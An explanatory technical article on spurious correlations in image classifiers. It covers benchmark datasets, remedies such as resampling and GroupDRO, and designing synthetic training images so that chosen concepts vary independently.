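# Training vision models on synthetic images with independent concepts

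## Concepts, correlations and how a model's reliance on them is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an image. Developers train it on labelled photographs, in which some things appear together far more often than by chance, such as waterbirds and water, or keyboards and computer mice. The network may learn to use the presence of one thing to recognise the other, and it then fails on images that show one without the other. One remedy is to make images in which the two vary independently and train the network on them, with or without photographs.

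A *concept* is any property of an image that people can name, such as an object, a part, a colour or a background. The *class* is the concept that the classifier has to predict. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link in the training data between the label and a concept that does not define it. Such a link may fail when the classifier is used. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, contains many spurious correlations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that most of its butterfly images also show flowers, and that most of its images of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the catch. They also cite the case of networks trained to detect pneumonia, which relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

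Several research communities study this failure under different names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among these names, and observe that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that exploits a spurious correlation.

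Two concepts are *independent* when knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Formally, P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b) for every value a of the first concept and b of the second. *Decorrelation* means changing the training data so that chosen concepts are independent or nearly independent.

### A worked example

The best-known test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class show the bird on its usual background and 5% show it on the other. The dataset has four *groups*, each made up of all the images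 that share one class and one value of the spurious concept, here the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Expected number if class and background were independent | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,729 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 953 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 825 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 288 | 100% |

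Of the images with a water background, 85.2% show a waterbird; of those with a land background, 1.6% do. The correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables puts the link into one number. It takes the product of the two matching cells, subtracts the product of the two mismatched cells, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(1,057 × 3,498 − 56 × 184) / √(1,113 × 3,682 × 1,241 × 3,554) ≈ 0.87

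Independence would give 0 and a perfect match would give 1.

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. One that always answers "landbird" would get 76.8%. The background rule is wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, but someone who saw only the average accuracy would have no reason to suspect this.

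### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), searches for the network parameters θ that give the smallest average loss over the n training images:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's output and ℓ a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Sorting the images by group turns this into a weighted sum of group losses, with each group weighted by its share of the data. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so a model can fail on all of them with little effect on its average loss. A rule that depended only on the bird and was right 93% of the time in every group would have a higher average error than the background rule, although it is plainly the better bird classifier.

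Large networks complicate this account because they can fit every training image, including the rare ones. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 100% training accuracy in all four groups, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, use a small artificial problem to show what can happen in such cases. Each data point has one core feature that always agrees with the label, one spurious feature whose correlation with the label is 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature, which makes it faster to learn. The ERM model separated the majority examples by the spurious feature and then used the noise to memorise the minority examples one at a time. Memorised noise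 doesn't help to classify new examples, so the model relied on the spurious feature at test time. Perfect training accuracy in a rare group is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the class.

### Measuring reliance

The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy when each group is scored separately. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average accuracy of 95%.

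A test set needs enough images in the rare groups for this to work. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class in their test set evenly between land and water backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. The background-only rule would be right exactly half the time on these images. To report an average that matches the training distribution, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's average accuracy back up to 95%. Comparing averages across papers therefore requires knowing whether each paper used this weighting.

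Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses. First, it can depend on very few images. The smallest test group in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, has 180 images, so at 85% accuracy the standard error from sampling alone is nearly three percentage points. Second, it requires someone to have identified and labelled the spurious concept. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of groups, so with a few dozen concepts most groups would be empty.

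Other measures do not use groups. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduces a set of photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object, such as flowers without a butterfly. A classifier that did not rely on the feature would give the class a low probability on these photographs compared with images that contain the object. Such features heavily influenced all the tested models trained only on the standard ImageNet set. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet reduced this influence but did not remove it.

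Researchers can also change part of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, and their baseline model's prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time. When they put objects on backgrounds taken from other images, the model named the background's class instead of the object's in 14.8% of cases. Such tests come closer to showing causation because only the background changes, though an unnatural-looking composite may itself affect the prediction.

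### The datasets that recur

Five datasets come up repeatedly in this literature, and their correlations have different sources. The correlation in Waterbirds is wholly artificial because its makers chose the proportions and composed every image.

In CelebA, the correlation occurs naturally. The task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious concept is gender. The 162,770 training images consist of 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. The correlation coefficient is about 0.31, far below that of Waterbirds, and gender alone could not serve as a classifier because most of the women are not blond either. ERM nevertheless did worse on CelebA than on Waterbirds in the experiments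 of Sagawa and colleagues, with 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, so the strength of a correlation alone is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A likely reason for the low accuracy is that the model relies on gender when hair colour is hard to judge, since answering "not blond" for a man is nearly always right.

MetaShift sorts real photographs by context. *Discover and Cure* (2023) describes a version in which the task is to tell cats from dogs. The training cats appear with sofas (231 images) or beds (380) and the training dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367), while the test animals all appear with shelves. The selection of photographs creates the correlation between animal and context. The correlation is complete, since no training cat appears with a bench or a bike and no training dog appears with a sofa or a bed.

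SpuCo Animals draws its photographs from ImageNet. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) describes more than 10,000 images in four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), which are split by background into eight groups. The animals were not pasted in, so the backgrounds are natural and untidy. Some experiments use only the dogs. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), for example, the task is to tell big dogs from small ones.

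COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds. Keyboards appear with mice, forks with knives, and cars with traffic lights because people photograph desks, tables and streets. The 80 kinds form 3,160 pairs, with natural, overlapping correlations among them rather than a single designated one. This makes COCO a much harder setting than Waterbirds or CelebA, which each have one known correlation.

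### Remedies that need no new images

The simplest remedy is *resampling*. Idrissi and colleagues compare two forms of it. Subsampling discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often during training. Either one makes class and background independent in the images the network is trained on. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images out of 4,795. Reweighting shows each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land, and in the artificial problem described above it worked only when training stopped early, before the model had memorised the repeated examples. Subsampling still did slightly better than reweighting on average across four benchmarks, two of them made of text, and Idrissi and colleagues use this result to question the habit of simply collecting more data.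 More photographs with the same mix of groups do little for the rare ones.

*GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the objective and leaves the data alone. In place of the average loss, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the largest of the group losses:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training example, raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly thus gain influence as training proceeds.

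GroupDRO fails if the network can fit the whole training set, because the loss then falls to zero in every group, leaving no worst-group loss to reduce. With default settings on CelebA, GroupDRO and ERM had the same worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. GroupDRO clearly outperformed ERM only after Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large parameters much more strongly or by stopping training early.

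*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts from the observation that a network trained by ERM often represents the bird as well as the background and merely gives the background too much weight in its final decision. The procedure has two stages:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and fit a new one on a small set in which every group has the same number of images.

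The second stage is logistic regression and takes minutes. On Waterbirds, it uses about 500 images to fit a layer with 2,048 input features, so Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and they average ten fits on different balanced subsets.

Researchers disagree about how well retraining only the last layer works against spurious correlations. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they obtained better worst-group accuracy by selecting features from all layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also tested the method on medical data and conclude that it can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to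 spurious correlations.

All these remedies need group labels, at least on a validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected their models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points depending on the method.

A more basic limit is that they all reuse the few existing minority images. Giving 56 photographs more weight does not add new birds, poses or backgrounds. The effect appears in the GroupDRO experiments, where a strongly regularised model's accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test on the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 on the largest. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) also say, in *SAGE*, that repeating minority images reduces diversity and encourages overfitting. Delzer and Bender add that having too few minority images in the validation set also makes model selection unreliable.

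Last-layer retraining does very well on Waterbirds with its 500 images, but much of that success comes from what the network had already learned on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues found that without this pretraining, worst-group accuracy after retraining fell from 92.9% to 53.9%. The drop was small on the far larger CelebA.

The 500 images come from a validation set with 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues could supply that many only because they composed the pictures themselves. They note that they had no way to generate more examples of the rare groups for their other datasets. Rendering scenes from 3D models, generating images from text prompts and editing photographs can provide such control over image content for other classes and concepts.

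## Designing a set of images in which concepts are independent

Before making any images, a designer can draw up a table with one row for each image and one column for each concept. A row might specify a waterbird, a land background, a cloudy sky and no people. Rendering software, a text-to-image model or an image editor must then produce a picture that matches each row. If the pictures match, the table alone determines how the listed concepts correlate.

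The definition of independence for two concepts extends to k concepts c₁, …, c_k:

p(c₁, …, c_k) = p(c₁) × … × p(c_k)

for every combination of values. The class is one of these concepts. The simplest way to fill in the table is to choose each entry at random without looking at the others, for instance by tossing a coin for each yes-or-no concept. The concepts need not be equally common. Waterbirds has water behind 26% of its birds, and a designer could keep that figure and still have independence, as long as it held for waterbirds and landbirds alike.

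### Random sampling as an intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) uses a causal diagram to explain where such correlations come from. In its example, a set of animal photographs shows cows in pastures and camels in deserts. An unrecorded factor, such as the country where a photograph was taken, influences both the animal and the landscape. Photographs from Switzerland show more cows and more green pasture, for instance. The landscape therefore helps predict the animal, although neither causes the other.

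An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. If d is the landscape and y the animal, an intervention on d removes the influence of the country on the landscape, so that

p(y | do(d)) = p(y)

where do(d) means that someone has set the landscape instead of merely observing it. With real photographs, as Ilse and colleagues remark, this would mean physically moving a cow to a desert. With synthetic images it only requires filling in the table at random. A coin toss does not depend on the country or on anything else, so it cuts all the links among the listed concepts, including links that nobody knew about. Concepts missing from the list keep whatever correlations the image-making tool gives them.

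Ilse and colleagues were looking for a cheaper substitute in *data augmentation*, which means altering existing training images at random, for example by shifting their colours. They state the condition under which this amounts to an intervention:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

Here h_d stands for the features from the landscape, h_y for those from the animal, and f for the process that turns both into an image. Altering the image must give the same result as altering the landscape before the image is made. Random colour shifts come close to this if the landscapes differ mainly in colour, but they also recolour the animal and cannot put sand dunes behind a cow. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no way to check whether an augmentation reaches all the landscape features or leaves the animal's features alone. They argue that an augmentation can still help if it weakens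 the shortcut more than it damages the evidence about the animal.

Rendering a scene from a table corresponds to the right-hand side of the equation because the designer sets the landscape first. Editing a photograph corresponds to the left-hand side, so it helps only to the extent that the edit changes the intended concept alone.

### Combinations, pairs and chance correlations

When a set of images is too small to include every combination of its concepts, its designer can still control how often each pair of concepts appears together. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far more than most training sets have images, but they form only 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, each with four combinations. COCO's 80 kinds of object have about 10²⁴ combinations but only 3,160 pairs.

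Random sampling makes concepts independent only on average. In a sample of n images, the correlation between two independent concepts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 images. The largest chance correlation would typically be about 0.03 among 190 pairs of concepts and a little under 0.04 among 3,160 pairs. These values are much smaller than the correlations of 0.87 in Waterbirds and 0.31 in CelebA.

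The frequency of the concepts is a bigger problem. The following table gives expected numbers for 10,000 images with independent concepts.

| | Each concept in 50% of images | Each concept in 5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a given concept | 5,000 | 500 |
| Images with a given pair | 2,500 | 25 |
| Images with a given set of three | 1,250 | 1.25 |
| Concepts per image, out of 20 | 10 | 1 |
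| Concepts per image, out of 80 | 40 | 4 |

Fair-coin sampling gives plenty of examples of each pair, but if the concepts are objects, it requires pictures with ten or 40 kinds of object. At 5%, the scenes look more natural, but the pairs become scarce. The expected count of 25 per pair has a standard deviation of about five, so one pair may appear together 15 times and another 35 times. Of COCO's 3,160 pairs, roughly 40 would appear together fewer than 15 times. The correlation coefficient barely reflects this variation, since five extra joint images change it by only about 0.01. Raising the expected count to 500 per pair at this frequency would require 200,000 images.

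### Balancing every pair exactly

Statisticians have long planned experiments with tables called *orthogonal arrays*, which remove chance correlations between pairs of columns. In an array of strength t, every combination of values in any t columns appears in the same number of rows. *Handling Constraints in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2018) gives this number as N/vᵗ, where N is the number of rows and v is the number of values each column can take. If each column is a yes-or-no concept and the strength is two, each of the four combinations for any two concepts fills a quarter of the rows.

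An array of 24 rows can accommodate up to 23 yes-or-no concepts in this way. Each of the 253 pairs shows all four of its combinations exactly six times, and every pairwise correlation is exactly zero. The 24 rows are nevertheless a minute fraction of the 8,388,608 possible combinations, and they leave strong dependence among three or more concepts. The smallest array makes the problem visible:

| Waterbird | Water background | Cloudy sky |
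|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain each combination once, so neither the background nor the sky alone predicts the type of bird. Together they determine it, because the bird is a waterbird whenever exactly one of the other two columns is "yes". A network could learn that rule without looking at the bird.

One remedy is to add a copy of each row with every "yes" and "no" exchanged. For the array above, this gives all eight combinations. For the 24-row array, it gives 48 rows that also balance every set of three concepts, though not every set of four. Another remedy is to use many versions of the array, each with its columns in a new random order and with "yes" and "no" exchanged in a random selection of columns. These changes keep the pairs balanced. Four hundred versions of the 24-row array would give 9,600 images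 with no pairwise correlation, and the dependence among larger sets would differ between versions and largely cancel out.

These arrays put each concept in half of the images. Exact balance is harder to achieve when concepts are rarer. If two independent concepts each appear in 5% of images, they must appear together in exactly 1/400 of them, so the number of images has to be a multiple of 400.

Software testers often use a weaker design called a *covering array*, which must contain every combination of values for each pair of parameters at least once, but not equally often. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give a six-row table that covers all pairs among ten yes-or-no parameters. By the formula they quote, eight rows would be enough for 20 parameters and ten for 80. Small tables suit testing because most faults come from interactions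 among a few components and a single failure reveals the fault. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) applies covering arrays to object detection in simulated driving and adds random sampling to catch faults that depend on more parameters than the array covers.

A covering array makes a poor training set. In the six-row table, each parameter is on in three rows and off in three, but all 45 pairs have a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3 because six rows cannot divide equally among four combinations. Coverage guarantees that the training set includes at least one waterbird on land, but the original Waterbirds training set already included such images.

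### Combinations that cannot or do not occur

Two concepts that vary across a set of images can be independent only if all four combinations of present and absent can occur. Some pairs don't allow this, because an underwater scene can't contain a burning campfire, for example, and every poodle is a dog. No sampling scheme can bring the correlation between such concepts to zero while both still vary, but the correlation may be small. Two mutually exclusive concepts that each appear in 5% of images have a correlation of about −0.05, compared with −0.5 if each appears in a third of images.

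Serra and colleagues work out what such prohibitions imply. If two of a pair's four combinations are impossible, then either one concept never changes or each concept determines the other, as with "indoors" and "outdoors". Either way, the designer can drop a column from the table without losing information. Prohibitions can also combine to imply new ones. If a poodle must be a dog and a dog must be an animal, then a poodle that isn't an animal is impossible too, even if nobody listed that combination as forbidden. Finding the smallest covering array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters less for training images than for expensive tests, because a designer who wants thousands of images has little use for the smallest possible table.

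*Handling Constraints in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* notes that constraints can make many rows invalid. Deleting invalid rows from an orthogonal array also introduces correlations between pairs of concepts that the prohibition doesn't cover. Suppose the first two columns of the four-row array stood for concepts that exclude each other. Removing the last row would leave a correlation of 0.5 between the first and third columns, which had been independent. By contrast, if a designer generates rows randomly by tossing a coin for each concept, then discards those that break a single prohibition, every concept outside the prohibition remains independent of the rest.

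Prohibiting several combinations of concepts can still create new correlations. For example, suppose an underwater scene can't contain a campfire or snow on the ground, and a fair coin decides whether each of the three concepts is present. Five of the eight combinations are valid. Among those five, campfire and snow have a correlation of 1/6, because both can occur only on land. A designer should therefore measure the correlations again after removing invalid rows.

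Changing the concepts is often better. Mutually exclusive concepts can become values of one concept, so that "day", "dusk" and "night" share a single column for the time of day. Some concepts make sense only when another is present. A dog's posture, for example, can vary independently of the background within the images that contain a dog.

Other combinations are rare but possible. Any two of COCO's 80 kinds of object can appear in the same image, though some pairs, such as a giraffe and a toaster, are seldom photographed together. Leaving such combinations out because they look odd would restore part of the original correlation.

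### How much balancing is desirable

Even when concepts can be made independent, it may be better not to. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that, in language data, balancing too little leaves shortcuts in place, balancing too much removes what the model should learn, and some correlations are worth keeping.

The example for the claim about too little balancing is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs instead of learning what "not" means. It would then misjudge "not very good" and have to guess at "good".

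This part of the argument also applies to images, as the array with the cloudy sky suggests. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Men Also Do Laundry*. They divided the digit classes into two arbitrary groups and turned up to three corner pixels white in each image. No single pixel was more common in one group than in the other, but some combinations were. For example, 80% of the training images with both left corners white belonged to one group, and this figure rose to 92% in the trained model's predictions. It rose from 80% to 99% for another pair of corners, and from 94% to 100% for all three corners. Measures that considered one pixel at a time showed no change.

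Zhao and colleagues also found such patterns in photographs. In imSitu, a dataset of pictures labelled with activities, "unloading" and "indoors" are each associated with men, but pictures of someone unloading something indoors are associated with women, since they tend to show laundry or dishes. Some methods that reduced bias for single attributes increased it for combinations. Combinations are common, since 78.8% of COCO images contain more than one labelled attribute. These findings are a good reason to sample all the concepts independently where possible, and to check sets of three or more when only the pairs are balanced.

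Schwartz and Stanovsky use the exclusive-or function to show that too much balancing destroys the signal. The function's output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so neither input alone predicts the output, but the pair does. If examples are added until each pair of input values appears equally often with both outputs, there is nothing left to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest document in a dataset, removes all information about the label.

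This conclusion does not directly apply to a designed image set, because the designer balances only a chosen list of concepts. Waterbirds still look like waterbirds when their backgrounds are random. But making concepts that define the class, such as webbed feet, beak shape and plumage, independent of the label "waterbird" would remove the evidence that the classifier needs. The formula for independence is the same for context and evidence, so someone has to decide which concepts define the class.

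The third claim is that balancing would prevent models from learning useful default assumptions. For example, a reader who is asked who the president of the United States is assumes that the question is about the present. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard such assumptions as essential to understanding language. They make an exception for social biases, where developers have good reason to discourage the default. They also concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Their opinion paper supports the claim with examples rather than a comparison of models trained on balanced and unbalanced data.

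Context can play the same role in images when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden. In the Waterbirds training set, an indistinct bird over water has an 85% chance of being a waterbird, so "waterbird" is a sensible guess. If the backgrounds were independent of the type of bird, a model would have no reason to put that chance above 23%, the share of waterbirds in the whole set. Its guesses would be worse on pictures with the original correlation but better on pictures without it. The case for independence is therefore strongest when the correlation is likely to change in use, or when acting on it would be unfair, as it might be if a system inferred a person's hair colour from their gender. How much accuracy a model loses on ordinary photographs has to be measured.

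### Whether a spurious correlation can always be removed

Designing the images presupposes that someone can name the concepts. The alternative is to let an algorithm find out which features are spurious by comparing several *environments*, meaning sources of data in which the spurious correlations differ, such as different hospitals. The algorithm looks for *invariant* features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove that this search can be impracticable even when the data contain enough information. The proof has four steps:

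1. Assume that there is a problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features among many, and in which no fast algorithm can find that combination although an exhaustive search can.
2. Draw fresh data from this problem for each environment and add one spurious feature, equal to the label times a number that differs between environments, plus noise.
3. Show that the hidden combination is now the only direction that predicts the label well and equally in all environments, and that an exhaustive search can identify it from a manageable number of examples.
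4. Show that any fast algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

This result needs only two environments. It depends entirely on the assumption in the first step, which is plausible but unproven. Zhou and colleagues base the assumption on an analogy with known hard problems, such as finding a fully connected cluster hidden in a random network, but they say explicitly that it does not follow from them. The result is also a worst case, showing that hard datasets exist, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that typical ones are hard. In their construction, the hard part is finding the true signal, since the added spurious feature can be recognized by how it changes between environments.

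Their other results concern how much the environments differ. They assume a linear model with normally distributed features, and in the main case the environments differ only in how strongly the spurious features follow the label. If there is no such difference, no amount of data can separate invariant from spurious features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

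k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the spurious correlations vary. Halving γ quadruples the requirement. The formula holds only if the environments vary in every spurious direction, which takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. That would be a heavy demand for photographs with dozens of correlated concepts, although fewer environments can suffice when the variation has a simpler structure.

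In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work. One is that invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, so a program can test the features one at a time. A designed image set is meant to meet this condition for every concept on its list, provided that the network's internal features correspond to those concepts. The hardness result therefore applies to discovering unnamed shortcuts in data that someone else has collected, and is not an objection to designing images with independent concepts.

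Zhou and colleagues count CelebA and Waterbirds among the easier cases, because each has a simple spurious signal that varies strongly. When they reduced the bias strength in Waterbirds from 0.9 to zero, worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% with ordinary training and from 79% to 87% with GroupDRO. Ordinary training on the unbiased version thus did better than the specialised GroupDRO method on the biased one.

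## What models learn from correlated and from independent images

When a classifier trained on photographs fails, the cause may be a correlation between concepts or some other property of the pictures. Toy images let an experimenter test which it is, because a program draws each image from a short list of values. The experimenter can correlate two concepts in one training set, make them independent in another, and keep everything else the same.

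Three collections of toy images recur in these studies. *dSprites* consists of small images that vary in shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. *3dshapes*, also known as Shapes3D, shows a solid object in a plain room and varies the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the viewing angle. *FunnyBirds* contains invented 3D birds assembled from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails.

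### Correlated concepts merge inside a network

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) studies *variational autoencoders*, networks trained without labels to compress an image into a few numbers (here ten) and reconstruct the image from them. Ideally each number would correspond to one concept, a property called *disentanglement*, but researchers had mostly tested for it on images with independent concepts.

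Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of concepts at a time and left all the others independent. They drew the values c₁ and c₂ of the chosen pair from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α adjusts for the different scales of the two concepts and σ sets how far a pair of values tends to stray from a straight line. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the range of values. For evenly spaced values, this gives correlation coefficients of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The strongest of these comes close to the correlation in Waterbirds, and the one in CelebA lies between the other two. They trained 180 models on each version of the data, using six kinds of autoencoder with six settings and five random starts.

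To test whether a model had mixed two concepts, they trained a classifier to predict each concept from the ten numbers and recorded which numbers it relied on. Two concepts have a high entanglement score if predicting them relies strongly on the same numbers.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
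| 3dshapes: object colour and object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested | 0.07 |
| 3dshapes: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | not tested | not tested | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (pictures of a robot arm): two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large in 3dshapes and small in the other two collections. Even in 3dshapes it nearly disappears at σ = 0.7, which suggests that the far smaller chance correlations left by random sampling do little harm. Models trained on independent images did not always separate the concepts. On another version of the score, based on mutual information, the two arm movements scored 0.49 when they were independent and 0.54 when they were most strongly correlated.

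An autoencoder of this type mixes correlated concepts because it models its internal numbers as independent of one another. Suppose the training images show people, whose height and foot length are correlated. If one number stood for height and another for foot length, the model would assign probability to images that never occur, such as tall people with tiny feet. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, such a model can match the distribution of correlated data only if it mixes the concepts. For example, it can mix two normally distributed concepts with equal spread by encoding their sum and their difference, which are independent however strongly the concepts are correlated. Similarly, in the models trained on 3dshapes, one number followed the direction in which size and angle changed together, and another followed the small departures from that line.

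The proof applies to models that learn to reproduce the distribution of their training images. A classifier has a different objective, so showing that it relies on a correlated concept requires separate evidence.

The model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely mixed size and angle but retained information about both, since it could reconstruct combinations of them that had zero probability in its training data. They therefore tried to separate the two concepts after training. They found the two numbers that encoded size and angle, fitted a linear regression from these numbers to the true values, and replaced the numbers with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labelled images, the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15. The linear correction failed in some other cases, such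 as when a concept like colour had no natural order. A small neural network could help in those cases.

Another remedy worked during training and needed no concept labels. Träuble and colleagues gave the autoencoder pairs of images that differed in exactly one concept, without labeling which one. The models often separated the concepts perfectly, even though the images kept the original correlation. Designed images can therefore be useful even when their concepts are correlated, because a pair that differs in a single concept carries information that a correlated set of unrelated images lacks. Making such pairs, however, requires holding everything else fixed.

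### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts concepts from an image and then predicts the label from those concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe it as two components:

1. For each concept k, a *concept detector* g_k takes the image and returns the probability that the concept is present.
2. A second model h takes the detectors' outputs and returns the probability of the label.

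In one example, a model detects dots and streaks in an image of a skin lesion and uses them to predict melanoma. If the model has wrongly detected streaks, a doctor can correct the entry for streaks and let h recompute the prediction. This correction, called an intervention, works as intended only if that entry carries information about streaks and nothing else.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, tested this with versions of dSprites and 3dshapes in which they could choose the number of correlations, λ. With λ = 0, all the concepts are independent. With λ = 1 in dSprites, each shape can appear in only half of the sizes, chosen at random from a range that depends on the shape. With λ = 2, each size also allows only half of the rotations, and the chain continues up to four links in dSprites and five in 3dshapes.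 They thinned out the remaining values so that every version of dSprites had about 32,000 images, regardless of how many correlations it contained.

Their *oracle impurity score* measures how much a detector's output reveals about other concepts beyond what the data's own correlations would allow. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small network predicts the true value of j from the detector's output for i. Another network makes the same prediction from the true value of i. The score compares the two tables of results:

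(2/k) × ‖π(detector outputs) − π(true values)‖

Here k is the number of concepts, each π is a k × k table of prediction scores, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score ranges from 0, for outputs that carry exactly the right information, to 1, for complete misalignment.

Accuracy cannot replace the impurity score, as an artificial test shows. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed two sets of outputs for five concepts. Both sets put every present concept above 0.95 and every absent one below 0.05, so both were perfectly accurate. In one set, each output's exact value within its range also encoded which of the other four concepts were present. That set had an impurity score of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for the other, while four standard measures of disentanglement hardly differed between the two.

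They also changed the background in dSprites so that each image had a 75% chance of having a shade of grey specific to its class. A bottleneck model trained on these images recognised the concepts in the original images about as well as a model trained without the shortcut, but it predicted the class poorly, even though the concepts fully determine the class in this dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the concept outputs also carried the background shade and that h had come to depend on it. The higher impurity scores support this explanation, and the fault would not have shown up in the accuracy for each concept.

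The ranking of model types by impurity was much the same whether the concepts were independent or strongly correlated. This does not show that correlation is harmless, because the impurity score is designed to subtract whatever can be predicted about one true concept from another. The score is therefore better suited to comparing models on one dataset than to measuring the damage that correlation does.

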